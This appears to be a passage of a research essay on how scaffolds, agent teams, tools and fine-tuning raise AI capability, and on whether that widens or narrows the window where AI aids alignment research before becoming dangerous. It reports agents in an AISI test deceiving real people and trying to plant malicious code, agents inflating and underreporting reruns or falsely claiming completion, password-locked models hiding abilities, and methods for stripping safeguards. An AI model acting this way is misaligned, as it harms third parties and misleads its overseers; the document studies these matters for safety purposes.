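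The choice of scaffold can also make a large difference outside software. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models in three scaffolds on general-assistant questions that call for web searches and reading files. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 had the largest gap between scaffolds, although Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold. Excluding attempts spoiled by a software fault, the model scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with a scaffold that divides the work among a planner, an actor and a rater.

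The 28-point gap does not isolate the effect of planning, because ReAct had a different web tool from the other two scaffolds and no text editor. Those two had identical tools but organized the work differently, and Starace's statistical analysis found that they gave Opus almost the same advantage over ReAct, so much of the gap could come from the tools. Starace also switched off the models' extended reasoning, which probably increased the benefit of a planning scaffold.

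Some models also perform much better in one scaffold than in another. In *PolyWorkBench* (2026), a test of long office tasks in several languages, Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded 92% of the time in Claude Code and 70% in Codex. The Chinese model GLM-5.1 varied by less than one point across four scaffolds. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the developer's report on another Chinese model, also describes stable performance across scaffolds. An evaluator who tests every model in the same scaffold to make the comparison fair may therefore badly underrate some of them.

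According to *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026), a change of scaffold can also alter which tasks a model solves without raising its overall score. Suppose a model solves half of a set of tasks with each of two scaffolds, but only 30% of the tasks are in both halves. An attacker can try both scaffolds and solve 70% of the tasks, while an evaluator who uses either score alone will report 50%.

Zhang and colleagues argue that, on long tasks, the scaffold often matters more than the choice among leading models. On SWE-Bench Pro, six leading models scored within 4.9 points of one another in a standard scaffold, while moving Opus 4.5 from that scaffold to Claude Code raised its score by 9.5 points. The comparison is tilted in favour of their thesis, because any group of leading models will have similar scores. They limit the claim to models of comparable strength, so it is not evidence that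 a scaffold can substitute for a new generation of models.

Cost differences are larger still. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed 18 models on a public leaderboard that records both accuracy and cost. In the most extreme cases, a scaffold designed for the task matched the accuracy of a general one for about a hundredth of the price, which they equate with two years of falling prices. Such a saving matters most to people with little money and may not raise the limit of what a rich attacker can do. The general scaffold they used as a baseline may also have been wasteful.

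### Teams of agents

A scaffold can also run many copies of a model as a team. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with teams in 260 configurations, giving each the same total compute. A team with a coordinator did 80.8% better than a lone agent on financial analysis, but a team of independent agents did 70% worse on a planning task in which each step depended on the last. Adding agents tended to hurt performance where a lone agent already succeeded more than 45% of the time. The 45% figure is rough, since their statistical model explained only 37% of the variation in performance.

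Teams of agents look better when the compute budget can grow. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 12 long tasks to agents running Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model. A program scored every attempt, and only the best one counted. Ten teams of ten agents scored 27% higher on average than 100 agents working alone. The members of a team had no manager and shared what they learned on a common forum.

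The advantage follows from how the best of several attempts behaves. If scores have mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected best of N attempts is approximately:

μ + σ√(2 ln N)

The square root grows very slowly, so ten attempts provide most of the gain from luck that a hundred would. Forming teams reduces N but raises μ. On one machine-learning task, a team's average score was 2.3 standard deviations above a lone agent's, more than the 1.4 it needed to win. A single team of 100 gets no benefit from repeated attempts, and it lost to ten teams of ten on all four tasks where Wang and colleagues tried it.

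Working in teams can improve a model's performance on both useful and harmful work. Teams gained 17% on that machine-learning task and 17% on a task that involved attacking a web browser, although on two other machine-learning tasks the differences were +9% and −2%. At equal cost, teams of the small model also beat the much stronger GPT-5.6 Sol on four of eight tasks. A model that seems too weak to be dangerous when it works alone may therefore be more capable in a team.

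*Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (Samway, D'souza et al., 2026) found that teams of GPT-5.6 agents outperformed single agents at rebuilding software from its observed behaviour, at three to seven times the cost. Most of the benefit came from planning. A lead agent that used helpers only to explore and plan did as well as one that delegated everything, at half the cost. When cheap models did the planning, the team kept 47.5% of the gain for 13.9% of the added cost.

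### How much skill a good scaffold takes

A scaffold is more likely to lower the upper edge if amateurs can build it. Petrov and Volkov tested this by opening two hacking contests to anyone's AI agents. In the first, four of seven agents solved 19 of 20 challenges. One of the four, CAI, had taken its developers about 500 hours. Another had taken an individual entrant 17 hours, and for a third, Palisade had only given Claude Code a suitable prompt. The contest was too easy to show whether the extra hours had made CAI more capable.

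In the second, harder contest, CAI solved 20 of 62 challenges, while Palisade's Claude Code entry solved 5. Petrov and Volkov attribute the low score to their set-up, which was not designed to work with outside machines, as about two-thirds of the challenges required. CAI's developers later reported in *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) that it placed first at several contests that year, including one where it captured 41 of 45 flags.

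The choice among competent scaffolds seems to matter less than it did in 2023 for a strong model on ordinary software work. It still matters a great deal when a scaffold lacks a necessary tool or suits a different company's model, and teams have added a source of gains that METR's 2024 study did not test. Gundlach and colleagues consider the possibility that future models will build their own tools and need no elaborate scaffold, but expect scaffolds to stay important or become more so. None of these recent comparisons gives a compute-equivalent gain, so the older figures of 5 to 20 are not safe estimates for current models.

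### Internet access, code and experiments

A tool brings in something from outside the model, so whoever runs the agent can grant or withhold it. Internet access provides facts newer than the training data, software to download and a way to reach other people. A hacking agent cannot do some tasks without it, as Palisade's second contest showed.

Code execution lets an agent test what it would otherwise have to guess. In the software-rebuilding tasks, the agents had no source code and had to learn what a program did by running it on many inputs. Samway and colleagues say this is why planning helpers are useful, since several agents can probe different parts of a program at once. Giving an agent fewer tools can also improve its performance. Zhang and colleagues cite a case at the software company Vercel, where cutting an agent's tools from 15 to 2 raised its success rate from 80% to 100%.

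Experiments need computing power in addition to the tokens a model uses to think. Wang and colleagues let agents repeatedly test their solutions to a machine-learning task for 12 hours. The second six hours raised a lone agent's average score only from 52.0 to 52.7. Two agents that worked for six hours each and shared their findings scored 5.4 points more than one agent working for six hours. A lack of new ideas seems to have held the lone agent back more than a lack of time. The comparison varied working hours but not hardware, so it doesn't show how much a larger computing cluster would add.

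### When elicitation causes harm

Giving an agent realistic tools can make the test itself dangerous. In July 2026, AISI was comparing two simulated networks, using seven models over 122 runs. It had given the agents internet access so they could download software, as a human attacker would, and had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse.

According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in 10 of the runs took 19 actions outside the test, aimed at real people and organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to press a maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. Agents also sent deceptive messages to real people, and one left public notes that later agents found and used.

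The activity began on 25 July. Three days later, AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI has found no evidence of resulting harm, but says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

AISI had deliberately opened the connection the agents used, so they had not escaped from their test environment. They were trying to complete the challenge, and no one had told them to deceive people. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not succeed within the rules, but agents also behaved this way in some correctly specified runs. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not reconsider soon enough as models improved.

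AISI could not say in its report whether the agent knew that its targets were real. In October, AISI published a follow-up on why Mythos 5 had tried to plant the malicious code. In separate simulations, AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra also made unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains, and did so more often than earlier OpenAI models.

AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the changes it made before resuming most of its evaluations at the start of October. AISI tightened control over internet access, began monitoring runs as they happen, and reviewed the design of its tests, which must now account for a capable model trying to go beyond its task.

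These precautions may make it harder to locate the threshold at which AI becomes dangerous. A criminal will not restrict an agent's network access, so a test that does could miss abilities the criminal would find. AISI hopes to keep its tests realistic with finely adjusted network controls. Developers face a related problem at the threshold where AI becomes useful for alignment research, because agents that do this research also need code, computers and long periods of independent work. AISI warns that capable agents in such internal research settings can cause harm even when nobody intends to misuse them.

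## What fine-tuning adds

An agent with a better scaffold still runs on the same model. Fine-tuning adjusts the model's *weights*, the numbers that determine what it writes. It can do three things:

- *Refusal removal* makes a model comply with requests it would have declined. It adds no ability.
- *Bringing out* makes a model do reliably what it could already do but rarely did.
- *Teaching* gives a model an ability it did not have.

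One training run may reduce refusals, teach the answer format, and add knowledge, and a test score alone does not show which of these it did. A model that scores zero on questions about pathogens may be refusing or answering in the wrong form, or it may know nothing about them.

Refusals seldom get in the way of alignment research, so removing them barely changes the threshold at which a model becomes useful for it. They can hold back someone who can reach a model only through a company's website, but anyone who has the weights can train the refusals away. Once the weights are public or stolen, the threshold for danger is the same as if the model never refused. Fine-tuning that brings out existing abilities or teaches new ones can lower either threshold, depending on the ability.

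Evaluators separate unwillingness from inability by testing a *helpful-only model*, a version that follows instructions without refusing. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) found that companies rarely published results both with and without safeguards, and argue that they should in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*. If a model lacks dangerous abilities even without safeguards, its developer can probably release the weights. If it has such abilities but reliably refuses to use them, the developer might still offer it through a restricted service.

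A helpful-only model is convenient because a developer can use it to test many abilities, as Redwood Research notes, rather than fine-tuning a separate version for each dangerous task.

### Demonstrations and grades

Supervised fine-tuning needs demonstrations, which are requests paired with good answers, and makes those answers more probable. Reinforcement learning needs only tasks and a way to grade the model's attempts. Nobody has to know how to do the task, but the model has to succeed sometimes, because training works by strengthening its successes. If it succeeds once in a thousand tries, a hundred tries have only about a 10% chance of including a success.

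*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) tests how well these methods recover ability that a model has but does not show. The researchers built models with a known hidden ability by training each one to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the good performance without the password.

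On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, probably because a one-letter answer carries so little information. Training on one group of problems also unlocked performance on others, including abilities locked with a different password. Demonstrations from a weaker model raised the locked models above the weaker model's level, though not to their full ability. When good demonstrations were lacking but answers could still be graded, reinforcement learning recovered most of the ability, provided the model's initial attempts were tolerable.

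*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues, 2025) compared elicitation methods on similar locked models. Fine-tuning worked best. Putting examples in the prompt or writing the start of the answer for the model worked fairly well, while steering its internal activity did not.

The locked models may make recovery look too easy, because a little fine-tuning had hidden the ability and a little more could undo that. Recovery would be harder with a model that resists its training. Greenblatt and colleagues also warn that the method may be unreliable when a model is more capable than the people who write the demonstrations.

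The clearest shortfall in their results was in critiquing faulty code, where training on reference critiques left a large gap. Of the tasks they tried, this is the closest to alignment research, since other researchers have proposed using such critiques to supervise AI. Attacks are also easier to check than most alignment work, so both methods are likely to be easier to use for attacks.

### How to tell bringing out from teaching

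Fine-tuning is probably bringing out a capability the model already had if a few examples are enough, performance recovers quickly, and the gains spread to tasks outside the training data.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, turn these signs into a measurement. Before each training step, they record how surprising the model finds the right answer, in bits. An answer that the model gave a probability of one half costs 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1 in 64 costs 6. If ℓᵢ is the cost of example i and L is the average cost of a new example after training, then over n examples:

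excess description length = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n × L

The result estimates how much generally useful information the model learned from the data. Suppose two models start at 6 bits per answer and end at 1. The first needs 6, 3, 1 and 1 bits for four examples, so it learned 11 − 4 = 7 bits. The second needs an average of 4 bits over 1,000 examples, so it learned 4,000 − 1,000 = 3,000 bits. Their test scores improved equally, but the first model had to learn very little. If the answers are random, the measure stays near zero however long training lasts, because nothing in the data helps with new examples.

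The pattern over larger data sets also helps distinguish bringing out an existing ability from teaching a new one. When training brings out an ability, the information the model absorbs per example falls steadily as examples are added. When training teaches an ability, that amount can rise at first, because the model has to see many separate pieces of a skill before it can combine them. Learning the answer format causes a separate, quick early gain, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer itself.

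One experiment supports the idea that prior knowledge causes the difference. When a model was first taught a related skill, such as multiplication in the usual notation, later training only had to elicit an ability the model would otherwise have had to learn. This reduced the information required by a factor of 10 to 100. An attacker may benefit in the same way from general skills the developer has already taught a model.

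Fine-tuning can improve performance substantially with very little information or very few trained parameters. *Bits That Count* reports that a few bits from a single example can often elicit a large part of a model's best performance. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the gain from full fine-tuning, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. For comparison, modern models have billions of parameters.

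Donoway and colleagues analyse only supervised fine-tuning, and their measure depends on the training recipe. The models in the experiments they describe had at most 14 billion parameters. Evaluators can still take from this work that someone with few resources can probably unlock a dangerous ability the model already has, whereas an ability that has to be taught presents a higher and more predictable barrier.

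### The safety gap

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, measured how much refusals conceal. They tested open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, before and after stripping out the safeguards. For each version they multiplied two numbers:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

Accuracy is the share of correct answers on a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. The questions are harmless in themselves, and the option the model rates most probable of the four counts as its answer, so a refusal does not lower the score. Compliance is the share of openly harmful requests that the model answers. The *safety gap* is the difference in effective dangerous capability between the two versions of the model.

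They removed safeguards by fine-tuning on 51 harmful requests with compliant answers, among other methods. The table shows their biology results for Meta's Llama 3 models.

| Parameters | Accuracy before → after | Compliance before → after | Effective capability before → after | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 57% → 57% | 2% → 58% | 0.01 → 0.33 | 0.32 |
| 3 billion | 66% → 67% | 3% → 70% | 0.02 → 0.47 | 0.45 |
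| 8 billion | 73% → 73% | 0% → 73% | 0.00 → 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 70 billion | 82% → 82% | 18% → 78% | 0.15 → 0.64 | 0.49 |
| 405 billion | 85% → 85% | 3% → 80% | 0.03 → 0.68 | 0.65 |

Accuracy barely changed, so the fine-tuning only removed refusals. The gap between the original and fine-tuned models tends to widen with size, though it narrows at 70 billion parameters because that model already complied fairly often. With safeguards in place, the largest model looks hardly more dangerous than the smallest.

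Greater knowledge explains only part of the widening. From the smallest model to the largest, accuracy after fine-tuning rose by about half, but compliance also rose by more than a third. Even a model that guessed at random would score 0.25 on this measure if it never refused.

Removing safeguards this way lowered the quality of answers to harmless trivia questions by 22 points for the smallest Llama model and by 5 for the largest. A method that needs no training removed refusals from most of the models with almost no loss of quality. People can also remove safeguards by accident. When Dombrowski and colleagues fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter model on 50 safe examples, its compliance with harmful biology requests rose from 0% to 74%.

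These are older open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, and Dombrowski and colleagues caution that two families cannot establish a general pattern. The safeguards were also simple, and none were designed to withstand fine-tuning. Accuracy was measured on benign questions, so the measure may overstate danger if models are worse at answering harmful ones.

Work from 2026 is mixed on how far the result carries over to stronger models. CTC at West Point's *Guardrails Under Test* describes refusal removal as uncertain at frontier scale, where it often degrades the model. *A Few Steps Further* (2026), however, finds that defences against malicious fine-tuning erode if the attacker keeps training. It reasonably counts a defence as working if it keeps the model from complying, or if the model complies but loses its general ability. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026)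 concludes that current safeguards typically fail against the range of changes an attacker could make, and treats worst-case fine-tuning tests as necessary before any release of weights.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI ran such a test in 2025, before it released the weights of gpt-oss-120b. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's own reinforcement-learning methods to make the model as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker who had strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not train such a model from scratch.

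They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to 0% without harming its general ability. For biology, they then trained it to use a web browser and gave it specialist data, including laboratory protocols with deliberate errors for it to find.

The biology scores rose substantially with fine-tuning. The released model had scored zero on long written questions about creating biological threats because it always refused, while the fine-tuned version beat the expert baseline. The fine-tuned version still did worse than experts at finding errors in protocols, even though its training included data made for that task. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to refusal removal and browsing, so little of it came from new biological skill.

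The researchers compared the fine-tuned model with OpenAI's closed model o3 and three open models. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High", the level at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

| Comparison model | How fine-tuned gpt-oss did in biology |
|---|---|
| o3 | one point better on a test of tacit knowledge, worse on OpenAI's other tests, similar on outside tests |
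| DeepSeek R1-0528 | slightly better on protocols, 3–5 points better on outside tests |
| Kimi K2 | about equal on tacit knowledge |
| Qwen3 Thinking | about equal on long written questions |

On a new set of troubleshooting questions, gpt-oss beat all three open models, with or without the extra training.

The cyber training achieved much less. Wallace and colleagues trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges and tested it on harder ones written for professionals. The improvement was within the margin of error, and the model stayed below o3. On simulated networks, no model succeeded without hints. Removing refusals could not help, since the original model had never refused these tasks. Browsing hardly helped either, because the model did not try to browse in 74% of cases and found something useful in only 4%.

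Other methods added at most four points. These included supervised training on successful attempts by a predecessor of o3, and having the model choose among several actions at each step. By extrapolation, the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching public code for flaws, but probably not while trying to stay hidden on a live system.

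According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either field. The results contributed to the release decision.

The study is a serious attempt at an upper bound, but the bound may be too low. Wallace and colleagues say their training sets were small and their scaffolds basic. However, they did not fine-tune the rival open models, so they probably overestimated how much danger the release added. They also point out that judging each release against existing models could let a series of releases each add a little danger and together reach the High level.

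### Broad and narrow training

Most of the cyber failures in OpenAI's study came from general faults that had little to do with cybersecurity. The model spent too long on slow commands, mishandled its tools, made poor use of hints and gave up on promising approaches. An agent running alignment experiments would fail in the same ways. Training that fixes these faults therefore helps with both alignment research and cyberattacks, as does training in code and mathematics, which both use. OpenAI's post-training of GPT-4, which METR credited with a large improvement across general tasks, was broad in this sense. In the notation for the band, broad fine-tuning adds to both g_R and g_D.

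Fine-tuning can improve a model's performance on kinds of task that were not in its training data. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes training a small security model with reinforcement learning on a mixture of cybersecurity, mathematics and instruction-following. Scores on two security tests rose by 5.8 and 9.7 points, and the mathematics score rose by 10.2. The largest gains were on questions that require combining several facts, which were not among the listed types of training data. On one such test the score rose from 9.6% to 54.8%. A jump that large outside the listed training data looks more like eliciting an ability the model already had than teaching it a new one, though some of the gain may come from the model learning to give its answer in the expected form. Performance at writing code fell slightly.

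It is less clear whether narrow training adds much to general skill. OpenAI's cyber result suggests that it adds little to a model already trained extensively as an agent, but *Feyospace-v1* (Li, W and colleagues, 2026) suggests otherwise. It reports that a seven-person independent team fine-tuned three open-weight models on 164,269 records of agents at work, keeping only records whose results held up when run. The tasks ranged from ordinary coding to firmware and complete exploits. The models improved by an average of 23.76% on CyberGym, a benchmark of real software vulnerabilities, and one of them ranked tenth on its public leaderboard with a success rate of 63.24%.

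The two results may not conflict. On capture-the-flag challenges, the kind OpenAI used, the gain was less than half as large, at 10.49%. The newer project also trained on much broader data. Li and colleagues think the main obstacles are the cost of realistic practice environments, reliable supervision and access to strong models to learn from, rather than model size. If so, OpenAI's 264 challenges were too few to show what narrow training can do. Neither study measured the effect on research skills, which the newer project's coding tasks may also have improved.

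A model's general ability can also exceed its skill at a dangerous task, in which case narrow training could raise that skill. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 shortly before the planned release of its weights. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It did not achieve the most serious kind of browser exploit in any of 41 tasks, while the leading models did so in 20 on average. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers a possible reason. American officials have accused Kimi's developer, Moonshot AI, of training on outputs from Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so such data would contain few examples of them.

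That explanation depends on a disputed allegation. But if K3's weakness comes from a lack of cyber examples, an attacker could supply them, and Li and colleagues show that a small team can assemble a large number. The British and American testers did no fine-tuning, so their scores are a lower bound on what someone with the weights could achieve. K3's safeguards also had not stopped it from attempting exploits, so an attacker could skip refusal removal and focus entirely on improving its skill.

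Biology depends more on knowledge, which developers sometimes try to keep out of the training data. OpenAI roughly halved several biology data sets when training gpt-oss, yet the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, which has similar general ability and was trained without that cut. The filtering had no clear effect, so adding the material back might not help an attacker much. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* reports that harmful knowledge can persist after filtering in models trained on DNA and protein sequences, and that common techniques, including fine-tuning, can recover it.

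## Whether usefulness and danger rise in proportion

Broad training helps an agent with both research and hacking, while narrow training may help with only one of them. Tokens, scaffolds and tools could also help one more than the other. If both gain equally, the band of capability where AI is useful but not yet dangerous keeps its width and planners only have to find where it lies, but if the gains differ, the band may be much narrower.

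### What unequal gains do to the band

In the width formula, elicitation matters only through the difference g_R − g_D. Each g is a logarithm, so in multiples of training compute the difference becomes a ratio. Let G_R and G_D be the compute-equivalent gains for research and for danger. Let W be the training compute of the strongest model in the band divided by that of the weakest, and let W₀ be the same ratio without elicitation. Then:

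W = W₀ × G_R / G_D

If elicitation is worth 5 times the training compute for research and 20 times for a dangerous skill, the tenfold band from the earlier case shrinks to W = 10 × 5/20 = 2.5, a factor of 4, or 0.6 powers of ten. With the gains reversed, the band widens by the same factor, to W = 10 × 20/5 = 40. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, the strongest models cross the narrow band in about five months and the wide one in about nineteen.

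The band exists only while G_D/G_R is smaller than W₀. A ratio of four would narrow a tenfold band but close a threefold one. Nobody has measured W₀, and the gains are uncertain too. If each gain estimate could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, their ratio could be wrong by a factor of four, which is as large as the effect in the example.

Average gains can also mislead, because an attacker needs only one route to a catastrophe. Suppose three routes would open at the same model strength without elicitation, and elicitation yields gains of 2×, 5× and 20× on them. The 20× route then determines when AI becomes dangerous. A research project, however, needs every stage, from choosing a question to interpreting the results, so the stage that gains least determines when AI becomes useful for doing research from start to finish.

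People can do the stages that AI does poorly, but this limits how much time AI saves. If AI does 80% of a project's work ten times faster and people do the other 20% at their usual speed, the project takes 28% of the original time, a speed-up of about 3.6. Even if AI did its 80% instantly, the speed-up would be only 5. Such a model would be enough for a plan that needs alignment research to go three times faster, but not ten times faster.

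### Why elicitation may favour danger

Extra compute helps most when a model can check whether it has succeeded. A hacking agent can check immediately whether a password worked, so it can discard failures without penalty, and every extra attempt raises its chance of success. A model that can't distinguish good answers from bad has to submit one at random, so extra attempts don't improve its chance.

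Much conceptual alignment research falls between these cases. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured how well models judge proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs on which the researchers had strong preferences. They estimate that a human researcher agrees with the preferred choice 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. With so few pairs, the margin of error on the model's score is about 10 points, so the model may be little better than guessing.

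These percentages roughly indicate how much extra attempts help. Suppose a model writes two proposals and keeps the one it prefers. If it picks the better one with probability q, it gets a fraction 2q − 1 of the improvement a perfect judge would get. That fraction is 54% for a judge as good as the human researchers and 20% for Fable 5. Real choices may be harder, since the benchmark leaves out pairs that divided the researchers. The benchmark also measures agreement with experts, who can all be wrong about which project will succeed.

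Training tends to widen this difference because reinforcement learning needs attempts that can be graded. Epoch AI found that AI progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It warned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

### Why it may not

Much alignment research is engineering with a measurable result. One standard problem is how to train a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one, since people may have to supervise AI more capable than they are. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which agents did better than human researchers on this problem. A program scored every attempt, so the agents could tell how well each one had worked, as a hacker can.

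Agents do not perform equally well on all measurable work, however. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that, by OpenAI's figures, agents inside the company succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs and completed 46% of research tasks that would take two to four hours, but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference.

A good score can also mislead in alignment research. A method that gets a model to pass a deception test may have made the model honest, or it may have taught the model to recognize the test. Success is easier to verify in a cyberattack, because the attacker knows whether they got into the server.

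Some dangerous acts, on the other hand, give little feedback and allow only one attempt. A group making a biological weapon can't find out whether it works on a population without releasing it. An intruder on a well-monitored network may lose access after one mistake, and an AI that tried to seize power and failed would alert everyone to the danger. If a plan has 20 steps and each has a 95% chance of success, the whole plan works only 36% of the time. Using spare tokens can't provide a second attempt, but it can improve the plan and allow rehearsals, such as an attack on a copy of the target's software.

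Even if each attacker gets only one attempt, society may face many attempts, and the chance that at least one succeeds grows with the number of attackers. Groups using the same model would tend to make the same mistakes, which makes that chance lower than if their attempts were independent. But a model that is unlikely to help any particular attacker succeed could still be too dangerous to release.

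Whether elicitation adds more to usefulness or to danger therefore depends on which danger sets the upper threshold. If that danger is the hacking of systems an attacker can probe freely, elicitation probably helps hacking more than it helps conceptual research. There is much less reason to think this about a biological attack or a takeover attempt.

### Tests of research ability

Recent tests suggest that models are better at the engineering in AI research than at the judgement it requires. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), a METR report, covered both kinds of work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models in one task had to design new AI evaluations, and METR researchers found none of the designs useful. In another task, models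 were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Both tasks resemble parts of alignment research. Researchers have to decide which tests would reveal a dangerous model, and much of the field's theory consists of arguments that no experiment can yet settle. Models are getting better at designing evaluations. METR rated newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at this, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. A design can be competent without being worth running, which may be why this improvement has not yet produced a useful evaluation. The comparison also measures the gain from a year of new models, not the gain from elicitation on any one model.

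Kirgis and colleagues tested AI agents on whole research projects, in what they call shadow evaluations. They took the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, before either paper was public. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on the questions for six days, with $3,000 in model credits, further credits for experiments and full access to the internet. The researchers who wrote the papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

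The agents did all the engineering without help, but the researchers scored the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents proposed directions close to those in the original papers, then dismissed them based on small, hand-picked or artificial data sets. They abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours.

Both agents finished with more than half of their model credits unspent, even though their instructions encouraged them to use the rest. A larger budget would probably not have changed their results, whereas hacking agents were still improving at 50 million tokens. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a survey, describes a related pattern in which agents from 2024 and 2025 beat human experts on AI research tasks when time was short but lost to them when it was long, so the experts made better use of the extra time.

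Lack of feedback can't fully explain the failures. The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times and never received an acceptance. The reviews raised many of the same problems that human experts later found, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning their experiments.

Better elicitation might improve these results. A scaffold that enforced a schedule, for example, might remove some of the faults, such as ignoring a page limit or misjudging the time left. But simply changing scaffolds was not enough. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex, they saw nearly all the same failures. Two projects are a small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, but the scores were low enough that this bias probably did not change the outcome.

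Agents also struggled in a test that gave them a numerical score to improve. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment based on Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a training method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Human researchers had published the method too recently for it to be in the training data of GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable 5. Each model had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access, and had to invent a training method that beat a strong baseline.

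Fable 5's method did not improve performance. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it also made training much slower, and adjusting for that reduces the figure to 15%. Even that improvement seems to have come from copying older methods that Sol could see.

Both agents then inflated their results by repeating almost identical training runs and keeping the best scores. If scores for a useless method vary with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average. The agents' reasoning shows that they knew the reruns would have this effect. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. In this test, extra compute raised the reported scores without improving the methods.

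Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably seen the human method during training. Astra did best, using a partial reconstruction of that method, but neither model fully matched the original result, so carrying out a known idea was still difficult. The experiment covers only one invention. Owen and Bye say the models did far better than those of a year earlier would have.

Misleading reports make AI less useful because people have to check everything. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites a test of ten models in Claude Code in which 641 of 849 failed runs ended with a message that the work was complete. Suppose a third of an agent's results are sound, and checking one takes a researcher a fifth as long as doing the work. Each sound result then takes three checks, or three-fifths of the original time, so the speed-up can't exceed a factor of about 1.7 however cheap the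 tokens are. Elicitation that made agents report honestly could raise this limit without improving their ideas.

### When both thresholds measure the same skill

The same skill can make an AI both useful for alignment research and dangerous. An AI that speeds up alignment research can also speed up the research that makes AI more capable, and faster progress is dangerous if it outruns safety work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) presents this overlap as a benefit, noting that an automated AI researcher can also be a safety or alignment researcher. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

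If both purposes require exactly the same skill, and the same staff elicit it for both, then g_R = g_D, and the width of the band depends only on how much research ability counts as useful and how much counts as dangerous. If the same amount of ability is enough for both, there is no band at any level of elicitation.

The skills are unlikely to be identical. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) argues that safety work may be harder to speed up because it is harder to measure, particularly if AI systems try to hide misbehaviour. Safety work could still speed up more at a developer that gives its safety team far more AI labour, since the amount of work done depends on allocation as well as skill.

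How much safety work can be done inside the band depends on how fast AI capabilities and alignment research each advance. Suppose capabilities advance v times as fast as before and alignment research goes s times as fast. A band that would have taken a year to cross now takes 1/v years, and in that time researchers can do as much alignment work as they would have done in s/v years at the old pace. If capabilities advance twice as fast, alignment research also has to go twice as fast to get the same amount done.

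### METR's assessment of Anthropic

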